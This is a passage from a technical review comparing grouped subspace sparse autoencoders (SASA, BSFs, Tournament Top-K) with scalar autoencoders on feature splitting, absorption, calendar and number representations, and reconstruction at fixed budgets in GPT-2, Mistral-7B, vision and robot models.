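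They also prove that splitting is not optimal in a simple case where a single feature is spread evenly over a sphere, only one group is active at a time, and the loss includes a small penalty on the nuclear norm of $D_kE_k$ (the sum of its singular values). Every optimal solution then uses the same group for almost all inputs. Without the penalty, splitting the inputs between two groups that span the same subspace would be just as good as using one. The theorem is compatible with the splits that Jerpelea and Ananthram found, since it covers only one feature and does not show that training reaches the optimum.

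The evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. Dalili and Mahdavi compared the 500 most active groups of one SASA model in pairs, measuring the largest cosine similarity between any direction in one group's subspace and any direction in the other's. The median was 0.131, and only 0.16% of pairs, or about 200, were above 0.5. This is good evidence against widespread duplication, but not against splits into perpendicular parts, which would also produce low overlaps.

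### Tournament Top-K

Jerpelea and Ananthram's remedy, Tournament Top-K, exploits the period in training when two groups that will share a feature still overlap. It starts after about 16 passes through the data, so that groups have time to specialise. The gate then processes each sample as follows:

1. Sort the groups by norm, largest first, and start an empty list of accepted groups.
2. Compare the next group with those already on the list.
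3. If it overlaps with one of them by more than 0.1, skip it and record a win for the group on the list. Otherwise, add it to the list.
4. Stop when the list has as many groups as the model may use.

If the overlap between two groups ever exceeds 0.5, the group with more wins permanently takes precedence over the other, even on samples where its norm is smaller. This overlap counts only the directions that the groups use, so its values are not comparable with those for the 83 pairs.

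Suppose groups A and B overlap by 0.2, with norms of 5 and 4 on some sample. The gate accepts A and skips B, which leaves room for a group with a different feature. On another sample, B may have the larger norm, and the gate accepts it instead. If A and B share a feature, each must now reconstruct all of it alone on the samples where the gate accepts it. This pushes both towards the feature's full subspace, so their overlap rises past 0.5 and one of them permanently replaces the other. Groups with separate features aren't pushed together this way and should drift apart as usual.

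A single threshold would not work well because many pairs that overlap early in training later settle on different features, and nothing distinguishes them early on from pairs that will split a feature. The 0.1 threshold catches true splits only about a third of the time, so its decisions have to be reversible. The 0.5 threshold is safer because pairs do not reach it without the tournament.

On the correlated data, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90, which removes more than half of the failures. (The starting share happens to equal the mean $R^2$ in the table, but it is a different measure.)

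This is a large improvement, but Jerpelea and Ananthram chose the thresholds using data where they knew which groups had split a feature, and they report no results for the method on a real model. If two real features overlap by more than 0.1 and occur together, the gate will wrongly drop one of them. This could happen often, because language models probably have many more features than dimensions.

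A simpler remedy would be to penalise similarity between all pairs of latents, as an existing design for ordinary autoencoders does. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that this took a lot of compute and was too strict early in training. It would also do little for a feature that has already split, because the two parts are nearly perpendicular.

### Several features in one group

Fixed widths can also cause separate features to merge. In the models with groups of width three, Jerpelea and Ananthram found as many as three one-dimensional features in a single group. The loss does not discourage this, because three perpendicular lines fit exactly in three dimensions and the gate counts the group once even if all three features are present.

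Merging can help reconstruction, because when two merged features occur together they need only one active group, which frees another. Any two features occur together in only about one in 1,350 samples of the independent data. This should be more common in language, which would strengthen the incentive to merge related features. A merged group is harder to interpret, because its norm may be 1 whichever feature is present. Its activations would have to be plotted to show that they form separate lines rather than one connected shape.

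Jerpelea and Ananthram's mixture of groups of different widths failed under every selection rule they tried, even though it had enough groups of width one to assign two to each of the 64 lines.

Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect an underlying problem that no selection rule fixes. Features attach to groups within the first few passes through the data, often to groups of the wrong width. Moving a feature to another group after that would temporarily raise the loss, which is the same obstacle Engels met with his shuffled groups. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that something like Tournament Top-K might help, but they did not try it.

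Dalili and Mahdavi instead give every group the same width and use the nuclear-norm penalty to shrink unneeded dimensions. They tested this with groups of width ten and features of one to eight dimensions. For one-dimensional features, the penalty cut the average number of dimensions in use from 7.1 to 4.2. For eight-dimensional features, it cut the number only from 8.1 to 7.9, and explained variance fell from 98.3% to 97.2%. The penalty adapts to the feature, but a group that uses 4.2 dimensions for a one-dimensional feature still has plenty of room for other features.

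Merging also affects crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once to compare them. Jerpelea and Ananthram built one with groups and found that it often put a feature unique to one model in the same group as an unrelated feature unique to the other. A group can do this by reserving some of its coordinates for each model, but a scalar latent can't easily do it because both models' decoders would have to use the same activation. Assigning groups in advance to one model, the other or both made such mergers much rarer.

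### DINOv3, CLIP and robot models

Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained BSFs with groups of width three on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. With artificial images that varied in colour, position, orientation, frequency and shape, they found groups dedicated to each property. With labelled photographs from ImageNet, however, most features were split across groups. Removing groups did affect the matching features, but they had to remove quite a few at once to see the effect.

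They give no figures for this, and a labelled category such as a dog breed may well consist of several real features. Splitting on this scale is still plausible, because these BSFs kept 64 groups active and extra active groups made splitting worse on the artificial data.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) gives a closer comparison with scalar latents. It mainly studies MolmoAct2, a model that turns camera images, written instructions and a robot's state into actions. The BSF had 21 active groups of width three, and the ordinary autoencoder had 63 active latents. Both were trained on the same activations.

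The researchers told the model to pick up one object, then edited as few latents as possible to make the robot reach for another. They scored each edit by how much of the effect of replacing the full activations it reproduced:

| What the edit changed | BSF groups edited | BSF score | Scalar latents edited | Scalar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object the instruction names | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
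| Where the objects appear in the image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Where the arm should move | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The BSF needed no more units than the ordinary autoencoder for any of the edits, but each of its units has three directions. The image edit used about 61 directions with the BSF and 36 with the ordinary autoencoder, which also scored higher. The BSF's clearest advantage came in 60 complete trials in which the robot had to put the object in a basket. Edits to the named object succeeded in 56 trials with the BSF and 45 with the ordinary autoencoder's scalar latents. The researchers conclude that BSFs are not better on every measure.

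The edit to the named object is the most relevant to language models because it acts on a word in the part of the model that processes language. In another example from the study, a single group covered words for fruit and vegetables that were mostly split across three scalar latents. But the text consists of short robot instructions, which vary far less than the text language models usually process, so the results are only weak evidence about how often subspace latents would split or merge features in language models.

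## Whether days, months and numbers appear as single latents

The calendar circles are also a natural test for SASA, because Dalili and Mahdavi trained it on the GPT-2 and Mistral-7B layers where Engels and colleagues had found them. The 2024 project never captured the months in a single group. SASA has wider groups and signed coordinates, so a single group can at least hold a whole ring.

### Months in Mistral-7B

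The Mistral version of SASA has 4,096 groups of width eight, and ten are active on each token. One group contains a ring of all twelve months in calendar order, which the design is meant to produce.

However, eight groups respond to month names, and the two main ones carry 67% of the group norm. In the scalar autoencoder that Engels and colleagues published for this layer, 77 latents respond to month names, and the 12 main ones carry 28%.

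Comparing 8 groups with 77 latents exaggerates the difference, because each group has eight decoder columns. The two main groups have 16 columns in total, slightly more than the 12 main scalar latents. If every responding unit contributed equally, two groups out of eight would carry 25%, and 12 latents out of 77 would carry 16%. The main units' actual share for months is about 2.7 times this even share in SASA and 1.8 times in the scalar autoencoder.

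The two autoencoders differ in more than grouping. The scalar one has an L1 penalty, twice as many decoder columns and about 285 active latents per token, while SASA uses 80 coefficients. An autoencoder with more active latents tends to have more latents that respond to any given word. A TopK autoencoder with an L0 of 80 would be a fairer baseline.

Dalili and Mahdavi also measured how finely ordinary autoencoders divide their features in general. They linked latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, then counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance in each resulting cluster. The median cluster had 1.67 latents per component in Mistral and 2.18 in GPT-2, which shows some redundancy but far less than the exponential numbers in the covering bound.

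### Time words in GPT-2

For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi looked for a group that responds to time words in general. They put days, months and seasons into templates such as "The meeting is on", added sentences about everyday objects for contrast, and scored each group by how well its norm separated time words from other tokens. They selected group 1473 from an autoencoder with 2,048 groups of width six. A random time word gives this group a higher norm than a random other token in 94% of cases.

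Group 1473 responds to days, months, years and seasons, and the four categories occupy separate regions in a plot of its coordinates. Weekdays may activate it most strongly, since each of the five web passages with the highest norms contains one. Dalili and Mahdavi contrast the group's six columns with the 35 latents in the 2024 clusters, 9 for days, 16 for months and 10 for years.

Those three clusters, one per category, also suggest that group 1473 merges several features, because the scalar latents for days resembled each other more than they resembled the latents for months. A token also seldom names both a day and a month, and a weekday ring of varying intensity needs only three of the group's six dimensions. The 2024 definition would therefore probably class the group's contents as a mixture.

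For a steering experiment on Mistral, Dalili and Mahdavi picked the group that best detects months and the group that best detects weekdays. These were different groups, which hints that the autoencoder represents the two categories separately. The Mistral autoencoder has twice as many groups as the GPT-2 one, so fewer categories should have to share a group, although the two models differ in many other ways.

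Dictionary size matters for scalar latents too. In a 2024 project, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B for latents that are active on the same tokens. They found clusters, including one for the days of the week. The clusters became smaller and rarer as the autoencoders grew from 768 latents to 49,152, which suggests that clustering occurs mostly in small dictionaries with coarse latents. An autoencoder with 2,048 groups is small by this standard. Training SASA with several times as many groups would show whether days, months and years are then represented by different groups.

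For now, group 1473 is better described as a merger of related features than as a single feature, because separate regions in a plot are not evidence of a shared direction. It could still be a single feature if GPT-2 has a direction for time in general and further directions that specify the kind of time. Clarke and colleagues describe a similar structure in Gemma, where one "hub" latent is active on the word "of" in all the phrases about amounts that they studied, and "spoke" latents separate "one of", "some of" and "all of". A group with one shared direction and several specific ones would be a compact version of that structure.

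The group is also too small to contain everything GPT-2 represents about time. A group of width six can cover at most six dimensions, but on Dalili and Mahdavi's temporal prompts, 14 principal components are needed to explain 90% of the variance in the raw activations. Some of that variance probably comes from the surrounding words.

The evidence that the group preserves the order of the seasons is weak. Dalili and Mahdavi averaged the group's coordinates for each month and fitted a linear map from the twelve averages to evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. When they averaged the mapped months by season, the four seasons came out in order. However, the fit has six adjustable coefficients for the twelve target values on each axis, so even random points would reproduce half of the target's variance on average. Averaging three months at a time would then usually put the seasons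 in the right order. The group may well contain a ring of months, since GPT-2 has one, but the season plot would probably look right even if it didn't.

Other SASA groups seem to cover broad topics. Group 1570 in Mistral responds to cities, countries and continents, which form separate clusters in its subspace. The prompts used to plot these clusters had the form "City: … Country: … Continent: …", so some of the separation could come from the labels rather than the places. A sports group has separate regions for fighting, for titles and tournaments, and for sport in general.

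### How the absorption test works

Plots of selected groups can't show how SASA performs on average, so Dalili and Mahdavi use a benchmark for absorption that David Chanin and colleagues developed. In absorption, for example, a latent that activates on words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" because a latent for "short" already supplies the S direction. Anyone using the first latent to find S words would then miss "short".

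The benchmark detects such gaps in several steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the model's own activations to predict a word's first letter. The probe gives a direction for each letter.
2. Find the autoencoder's main latents for the letter by adding up to ten, one at a time, for as long as each improves the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03.
3. On each word that the probe classifies correctly, measure how much each latent contributes along the letter's direction.
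4. Record absorption if the main latents supply too little and up to three others supply at least 40%.

Mean absorption measures how much of the direction comes from latents other than the main ones. Full absorption is the share of words on which every main latent is inactive and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of it.

For first letters, Dalili and Mahdavi apply the test to SASA's individual coordinates, which is odd because single coordinates have no fixed meaning. This also makes full absorption a lenient measure for SASA. If any part of a group's subspace is useful on a word, the whole group switches on, so its coordinate for the letter is almost never exactly zero. Mean absorption is less affected by this problem.

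Their extension of the test avoids the difficulty by treating each concept family as one unit. It covers ten families of 4 to 16 members each, and the probe predicts only whether a token belongs to the family. The activations come from ordinary text in the Pile.

### Absorption results

The main comparison uses layer 7 of GPT-2, with 24,576 decoder columns and 300 million training tokens for every design. The scalar baselines are TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, and the table gives the best of the three in each setting.

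| Mean absorption (lower is better) | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept families, SASA | 5.5% | 23.9% | 45.7% |
| Concept families, best scalar design | 32.0% | 46.4% | 54.3% |
| First letters, SASA | 10.7% | 11.3% | 21.5% |
| First letters, best scalar design | 9.1% | 21.7% | 23.1% |

SASA clearly outperforms TopK on concept families, but its lead shrinks as more groups become active. With 49,152 columns and an L0 of 240, SASA scores 58.1% and TopK 58.6%, a difference within the variation between seeds. Splitting also increased with the number of active groups in Jerpelea and Ananthram's artificial data.

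At an L0 of 120, full absorption on families is 10.9% for SASA and 25.0% for the best scalar design. SASA's figure is only 0.8% at L0s of 60 and 240, so its result at 120 looks erratic. These figures are averages over at most ten families, and a complete failure on one of ten would add ten points to the average.

On first letters, SASA has the lowest mean absorption in four of nine settings, which combine three dictionary sizes with three values of L0. BatchTopK beats SASA at an L0 of 60, on both mean and full absorption. SASA's large lead at an L0 of 120 is partly due to a poor result for TopK, which scores 21.7% there but 13.8% with half as many columns and 13.2% with twice as many. TopK beats SASA at both of those sizes.

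These figures are much less favourable than the ones Dalili and Mahdavi gave in June. In their matched comparison on GPT-2, mean first-letter absorption was 4.6% for SASA and 11.4% for TopK. In November, SASA's absorption was at least 10% in all nine settings. The score for the published Mistral autoencoder, which is the same model in both versions, rose from 24.0% to 66.1%. Absorption scores evidently depend a lot on the details of the evaluation, so comparisons within one table are safer than comparisons between tables.

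The family test also favors autoencoders that detect a whole family with a few latents. Suppose a scalar autoencoder has one reliable latent for each month. If the limit of ten main latents applies to families too, the test would select ten of these and count the other two months as absorbed, for a score of about 17%. For a family of 16 members, with one reliable latent per member, the score would be about 38%. This is fair if the goal is to detect the whole family with a few latents, but it is not evidence that the scalar autoencoder represents months badly.

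### Predicting which month or day

A group that detects months is more useful if its coordinates also identify the month. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this by training a classifier on the activations of a few selected units to predict the family member. With the main GPT-2 setting and an L0 of 120, the results were:

| Decoder columns available | SASA | Best scalar design (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
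| 6 (one group or up to six latents) | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| 24 (up to four groups or 24 latents) | 94.8% | 86.7% |

The lead falls from 17 points to 8 with the larger budget, although SASA makes fewer than half as many errors in both cases.

The selection rule favours groups over scalar latents. Dalili and Mahdavi rank units by how well they detect the family, counting only units that are active on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that responds only to March is active on roughly a twelfth of the month examples, so it is ineligible even though it identifies March perfectly. The eligible scalar latents respond to many members alike, so they are poor at telling members apart. A group has several coordinates, so it can detect the family and also encode the member.

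Results from a smaller dictionary of 12,288 columns suggest that this rule often excludes scalar latents. At an L0 of 30, TopK stayed at 51.6%, BatchTopK at 48.5% and Matryoshka at 52.7% when the budget rose from 6 to 24 columns, most likely because no further latents were eligible. At an L0 of 240, BatchTopK had eligible latents for only seven of the ten families.

A fairer test would let each design use the columns that best predict the member. Six columns would still be few for months, since one latent for each of six months and a guess among the other six would give an accuracy of 7 in 12, or 58%. Six such latents would be enough for weekdays, because the seventh day would be the one on which none of them fires. With 24 columns, every family in the test could have one latent per member, and SASA's lead might then disappear.

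The results do support the narrower claim that when a SASA group detects a family, it usually also encodes the member, so anyone who finds the group doesn't need to look elsewhere for that information. Scalar latents that detect a family are less informative about the member.

### Steering with the month and weekday groups

Dalili and Mahdavi also test whether these groups affect Mistral's output. Their prompts name a day or month and then repeat the sentence up to that name, such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They intervene in the selected group's subspace in layer 8, at the first mention of the name, and measure the total probability of weekday or month names as the next token.

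They select the groups on separate text, with 150 examples of each name and 20,000 other tokens, and include "May" and "March" only where these words are dates. The first control uses the group that ranks second at detecting the same concept, to test whether the chosen group matters more than a close alternative. The second control swaps the concepts, using the weekday group in the month prompts and the month group in the weekday prompts. An effect that also appeared after the swap would not be specific to months or weekdays.

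The experiment measures the total probability of all the names in a category, which could stay the same even if an intervention changed the prediction from Monday to Thursday. It therefore gives evidence about whether a group helps the model produce month names, but not about whether the position around the ring determines which month. To test that, the 2024 circle interventions could be repeated with SASA by moving the activation within the month group and checking whether the predicted month changes to match.

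### Automatic labels for groups

SASA does worse than scalar latents on AutoInterp, which tests how well a language model can describe a unit. The language model (here OpenAI's GPT-4o mini) writes a short explanation from examples of text that activate the unit, then uses the explanation to predict which other texts activate it. SASA scored 83.2%, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for the scalar designs. In June, the gap with the best scalar design was less than one point.

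Dalili and Mahdavi sampled 1,000 units and measured a group's activity by the norm of what it adds to the reconstruction. This norm doesn't capture position inside the group, where SASA is supposed to hold its extra information. A lower score is unsurprising for groups like 1473, since one description has to cover days, months, years and seasons.

### Numbers

Numbers would be a better test than months in some ways, because there are far more of them, they have a natural order, and models need them for arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalized helix. A helix advances along a straight axis while going around a circle, and a generalized helix can go around several circles with different periods. Their interventions gave strong evidence that the models use this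 shape to add and subtract. They propose that the models add two numbers by rotating the numbers' helices to produce the helix for the sum.

No one appears to have tested whether a single subspace latent captures a number helix, or any known circle of numbers, in a language model. SASA's evaluation includes "numbers" as one of its ten concept families, but its absorption and prediction tests don't depend on the order or spacing of the numbers. The absorption test measures whether the same groups respond to all members of a family, and the prediction test measures whether a classifier can tell the members apart. A group that placed the numbers at random, well-separated points would do as well on both tests as one that placed them on a helix. The main scores are also averages over all the families.

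A number helix might not fit in the groups that SASA uses, which have six or eight dimensions. A helix with four periods would span nine dimensions, one for the straight axis and two for each circle. It could fit in a group with 16 dimensions, but training might still give each circle its own group. That split could be correct if the circles are separate features for different properties of a number, such as its last digit.

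A single group can represent a helix when the data is simple enough. Dalili and Mahdavi embedded an artificial helix in 64 dimensions with 5% noise and trained dictionaries of 256 columns. One SASA group represented the whole curve, while scalar designs split it among many latents.

The nearest evidence from a trained model comes from robotics. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, single groups of width three encode continuous quantities such as the position of the robot's gripper. Linear probes predicted ten variables, including gripper position and progress through the task, from one group or one scalar latent at a time. Probes on the best group were usually more accurate than probes on the best scalar latent, especially in the middle and later layers. But a probe on a group has three inputs and a probe on a scalar latent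 has one, so groups would have some advantage even without a better representation. Gripper positions are also physical measurements, and a language model may represent number words quite differently.

Language models' sparse autoencoders sometimes spread a graded quantity over several scalar latents. In the Gemma cluster for phrases about amounts, Clarke and colleagues found that the balance between the "some of" and "all of" latents shifts gradually from "many of" to "almost all of". In GPT-2, a cluster of five latents tracks a token's distance in characters from the start of the last part of a web address. Several scalar latents already encode each of these quantities together, so both would be reasonable first targets for a subspace latent.

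A proper test on numbers would take the activations for a range of integers, find the group that responds most strongly, and measure how much of the known helix that group reproduces by itself. Moving the activation along the helix within that group should change the model's answer to an addition problem by the matching amount.

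## Reconstruction at a fixed budget

SASA has lower absorption on concept families, but at equal L0 its reconstructions preserve less of GPT-2's performance than those of ordinary autoencoders. Some loss is expected because grouping restricts the code, though the size of the loss depends on how the budget is counted.

### Why grouping limits the code

Take any dictionary with $K$ groups of width $r$. A grouped code can use all the columns of any $s$ groups. An ordinary code with the same L0 can use any $s \times r$ columns, and one of its options is to pick the columns of those same $s$ groups. For every activation $x$, therefore,

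$$\min_{a\,:\ \text{any } sr \text{ columns}} \|x - Da\|_2^2 \;\le\; \min_{a\,:\ s \text{ whole groups}} \|x - Da\|_2^2$$

An ordinary code that allows negative activations and chooses its columns optimally reconstructs at least as well as a grouped code. Because this is true of every dictionary, it is also true of the best one.

Suppose a dictionary has two groups of width two, all four columns are perpendicular, and L0 is 2. An activation has coordinates (3, 0.5) in the first group and (2, 0.5) in the second. The grouped code has to keep one whole group, so at best it keeps the first and leaves a squared error of $2^2 + 0.5^2 = 4.25$. The ordinary code keeps the 3 and the 2, leaving an error of $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. If the coordinates were (3, 2) and (0.5, 0.5) instead, both codes would keep the same two numbers. Grouping adds a lot of error when many features need only one direction,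 but none when features fill their groups.

Real autoencoders differ from this ideal in two ways. First, ordinary autoencoders seldom have negative activations, so, as with the weekday circle, they need a column and its opposite to match each column of a grouped code. This doubles the number of columns, though L0 can stay the same.

Second, a trained encoder doesn't choose its columns optimally, because it computes every activation with one linear map and keeps the largest ones. A norm gate keeps a small coordinate if the rest of its group is large, while TopK would usually drop it. Training also falls short of the optimum. *Aligned Training* improved reconstruction at matched L0 by changing only the training method, and the change still helped when the training data grew from 50 million to 500 million tokens. A trained ordinary autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations less accurately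 than a grouped one, even though the best possible ordinary code is at least as accurate as any grouped code.

This happened on the artificial data of Dalili and Mahdavi, in which every activation is the sum of four features with up to 16 dimensions each. They trained TopK and SASA with 4,096 columns and measured the explained variance within each feature's own subspace:

| Dimensions of the feature | TopK, L0 = 64 | SASA, width 16, L0 = 64 | TopK, L0 = 32 | SASA, width 8, L0 = 32 |
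|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 97.8% | 99.6% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 96.6% | 98.4% | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| 12 | 94.6% | 97.8% | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 92.6% | 95.6% | 47.1% | 83.0% |

At an L0 of 64, SASA reconstructed every kind of feature better than TopK did, except one-dimensional features. TopK used about two columns per dimension (2.0 columns for a one-dimensional feature and 31.8 for a 16-dimensional one), as expected if each axis needs a positive and a negative latent.

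At an L0 of 32, TopK no longer had enough active latents for the 16-dimensional features. It spread each one over 647 columns on average, the kind of splitting that the covering bound predicts, and still recovered less than half of the variance. SASA had difficulty with 12-dimensional features because each needs two groups of width eight. Four such features therefore need eight groups, but only four can be active at this L0.

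### Matched results on GPT-2

On GPT-2, SASA did worse than TopK at every L0. In the main comparison, with 24,576 columns and an L0 of 120, SASA's CE score was 98.7% and TopK's was 99.6%. SASA's reconstructions therefore raised the loss about three times as much as TopK's. If setting the activations to zero raised the loss by 8, as in the earlier example, the increases would be about 0.10 for SASA and 0.03 for TopK.

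Dalili and Mahdavi also measured CE scores at four values of L0 with 12,288 columns:

| L0 | SASA, width 6 | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95.8% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| 60 | 97.3% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| 120 | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 240 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The gap between SASA and TopK narrows from 2.9 points to 0.5 as L0 rises. SASA loses roughly three times as much performance as TopK at every L0, so the relative gap hardly changes. The three ordinary designs score almost the same, so the gap is similar whichever one is the baseline.

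Doubling the number of columns at an L0 of 120 helps little, raising SASA's score from 98.5% to 98.7% and TopK's from 99.5% to 99.6%. The larger TopK autoencoder has enough columns to hold every column of the smaller SASA model and its negative, so the theoretical argument applies to this pair even if TopK's activations are never negative. As predicted, TopK scores well above SASA here, at 99.6% against 98.5%. But TopK does nearly as well with half the columns, so non-negative activations seem to reduce its score only slightly.

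SASA reconstructed most multidimensional features better on artificial data but did worse than TopK on GPT-2. The most likely reason is that most features in layer 7, as Engels suspected, do not fill six dimensions and so waste some of a group's coefficients.

SASA and the ordinary autoencoders were trained differently. SASA's learning rate rose gradually over the first 1,000 steps (warm-up), and its inputs were layer-normalized, which puts all activations on a similar scale. The ordinary autoencoders had neither. Warm-up is more likely to have helped SASA than hurt it. Layer normalization could have helped or hurt, since it stops tokens with unusually large activations from dominating the training loss. SASA's loss also included the nuclear-norm penalty, which trades some reconstruction accuracy for groups with fewer dimensions. A SASA run with groups of width one and no penalty would show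 how much of the gap comes from grouping.

### Other ways to count the budget

Equal L0 is not the only reasonable basis for comparison. With 12,288 columns, SASA with 40 active groups has about the same CE score as TopK with 60 active latents, but the two codes differ in every other respect:

| | SASA | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| CE score | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Active units | 40 | 60 |
| Active scalars (L0) | 240 | 60 |
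| Bits needed to name the active units | 280 | 543 |

Measured by the number of features someone has to look up, SASA uses a smaller budget, but measured by the number of activations, it uses four times as much. Neither count is fully satisfactory. Counting features leaves out the work of interpreting a position in six dimensions, and counting activations treats a feature's six coordinates as six unrelated features.

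Researchers have not settled on one way to measure sparsity. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* counts active groups, arguing that a group's norm would no longer measure the presence of one feature if its coordinates could switch on separately. But the paper's comparison with scalar latents used equal numbers of active scalars.

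Bits give a common unit for the two kinds of cost. Naming $s$ active groups out of $K$ takes

$$\log_2\binom{K}{s}$$

bits, because that many bits are enough to give every possible set of groups its own label. In the main GPT-2 setting, the totals given earlier (about 180 bits for SASA and 1,090 for an ordinary autoencoder) amount to a saving of 7.6 bits for each active coefficient. This is a comparison at equal L0, though, where SASA's reconstruction is worse.

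The comparison at nearly equal CE scores is closer. SASA uses 263 fewer bits to identify its units but has to transmit 180 more coefficients. Its code is therefore shorter only if these coefficients take less than about 1.5 bits each on average, which is not much for a number that can be positive or negative. However, a coordinate that barely varies takes almost no bits, and a group that holds a one-dimensional feature may have several of these. Without knowing how much SASA's coordinates vary, we can't tell which code is shorter.

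### Description length on DINOv3

Fel and colleagues compared featurizers for the vision model DINOv3 by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation with a fixed amount of error. Their reconstruction scores improved whenever they added more groups, made more of them active, or made them wider. Comparing description lengths avoids the bias of a comparison at an equal number of active groups, which would always favour the widest ones.

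The description has four parts. With $\delta$ for the allowed error and $N$ for the number of tokens that share the dictionary,

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{K}{s} + L_\delta(a) + L_\delta(x - \hat{x}) + \frac{1}{N}L(D)$$

The total is the number of bits needed to identify the active groups, encode their coordinates and encode the reconstruction error, plus a share of the bits needed to encode the dictionary. A coordinate with variance $\sigma^2$ takes about $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + \sigma^2/\delta)$ bits, where $\delta$ is the allowed error, so a coordinate whose variance is 15 times the allowed error takes two bits. By this formula, the break-even value of 1.5 bits on GPT-2 corresponds to a variance about seven times the allowed error.

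To choose $\delta$, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and checked when simple classifiers trained on them began to fail. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until the explained variance fell to about 80%. Depth estimation needed about 90%. For their main results, they allowed an error of 20% of the variance.

Fel and colleagues then trained 96 versions of each BSF, with groups of width 1 to 32. Wider groups leave less for the third term to describe but have more coordinates to transmit. For the Grassmannian design, widths of two to four gave the shortest description at every dictionary size, and the best width fell slightly as the number of groups grew. Results were similar at other error levels. The differences near the minimum were small, so they trust the general trend more than any exact width.

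The vanilla design benefited less from grouping. Its best widths were one to three, so in some settings an ordinary dictionary gave the shortest description. Fel and colleagues suggest that the vanilla design's less constrained decoder can already spread structure across several latents. The difference may also come partly from the baselines. At width one, the Grassmannian design is an ordinary autoencoder whose encoder has to reuse the decoder's directions, which makes it a weaker baseline than one with a free encoder. The group lasso worked with the widest groups but left more for the third term to describe.

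The range of settings also favoured groups. No version had more than 64 active groups, so the ordinary autoencoders had at most 64 active scalars, while those with groups of width four could have 256. An ordinary autoencoder with 200 active latents might have given a shorter description than any in the test, but with the largest dictionary, each latent beyond the 64th would need up to nine bits to identify it, plus the bits for its activation.

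An allowed error of 20% would be far too high for a language model. One SASA model explains 98.8% of the variance in GPT-2's activations but has a CE score of only 97.1%. A description-length test on GPT-2 would need to set the allowed error according to how much that error affects next-token prediction, and the best width could then be different.

There is some evidence that small subspaces can compress raw GPT-2 activations. Dalili and Mahdavi sorted activations into 256 clusters and fitted 16 directions to each cluster. This captured 84.0% of the variance in new activations, while 256 directions shared by all activations captured 74.5%. The clustered description is also much shorter, because it uses 16 coefficients and an eight-bit cluster label instead of 256 coefficients. But the cluster centres may account for much of the variance captured, and each activation belongs to a single cluster,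 whereas SASA adds several groups together.

### Narrower and wider groups

Dalili and Mahdavi also varied SASA's group width while keeping the number of columns at 12,288. The next table shows their results at an L0 of 120, with TopK for comparison and the number of bits needed to identify the active units. Both absorption columns show mean absorption, and lower is better.

| Group width | Active units | Bits to name them | CE score | First-letter absorption | Family absorption |
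|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 120 | 970 | 99.5% | 13.8% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 60 | 480 | 99.0% | 12.3% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 30 | 240 | 98.8% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| 6 | 20 | 160 | 98.5% | 15.1% | 25.5% |
| 8 | 15 | 120 | 98.4% | 13.2% | 5.1% |

The CE score falls steadily as groups get wider. All the SASA models share one design, so differences between SASA and TopK in warm-up or normalization can't explain this trend. The trend is the best evidence that grouping itself makes reconstruction worse. The score falls as much from TopK to width two as from width two to width six. This is consistent with the first step removing about 490 bits of choice and the second about 320, but the differences in training may also contribute to the first drop.

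Groups of width two close between a third and 60% of the gap in CE score between groups of width six and TopK, depending on L0. At an L0 of 30, for example, the CE score is 95.8% for width six, 96.8% for width two and 98.7% for TopK.

At an L0 of 120, wider groups give better results on concept families but worse reconstruction. SASA with groups of width two has about the same family absorption as TopK, as expected, because two coordinates are too few to represent most families of 4 to 16 members, so these families have to be split across several groups. Wide groups do better, partly because any unit that covers a whole family scores well on this test.

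This pattern does not hold at every L0, and no single width is best on both kinds of absorption. With groups of width eight, family absorption rises from 5.1% at an L0 of 120 to 50.5% at 240. At 240, it is 36.6% for width six and 78.9% for width two, which is worse than TopK's 59.1%. First-letter absorption shows no clear trend with width at an L0 of 120, but at 30 it is 7.7% for width two and 14.9% for width six.

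Predicting the family member depends less on width. With 24 columns available and an L0 of 120, accuracy is 92.4% for width two, 95.7% for widths four and six, and 91.4% for width eight, compared with 84.4% for TopK. At this L0, width four also reconstructs slightly better than width six, but it has more family absorption. Narrower groups may therefore suit anyone who mainly wants to read a feature's value from a few coordinates.

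### Comparisons with published autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi also compared SASA with two older autoencoders that other researchers had published. Both use a ReLU and an L1 penalty. The one for Mistral-7B comes from the 2024 work on calendar circles. These comparisons differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of grouping:

| | GPT-2, ReLU | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral, ReLU | Mistral, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
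| Decoder columns | 24,576 | 12,288 | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| Training tokens | 300 million | 150 million | 1 billion | 500 million |
| L0 | 60 | 60 | 285 | 80 |
| CE score | 98.0% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Explained variance | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 98.6% |

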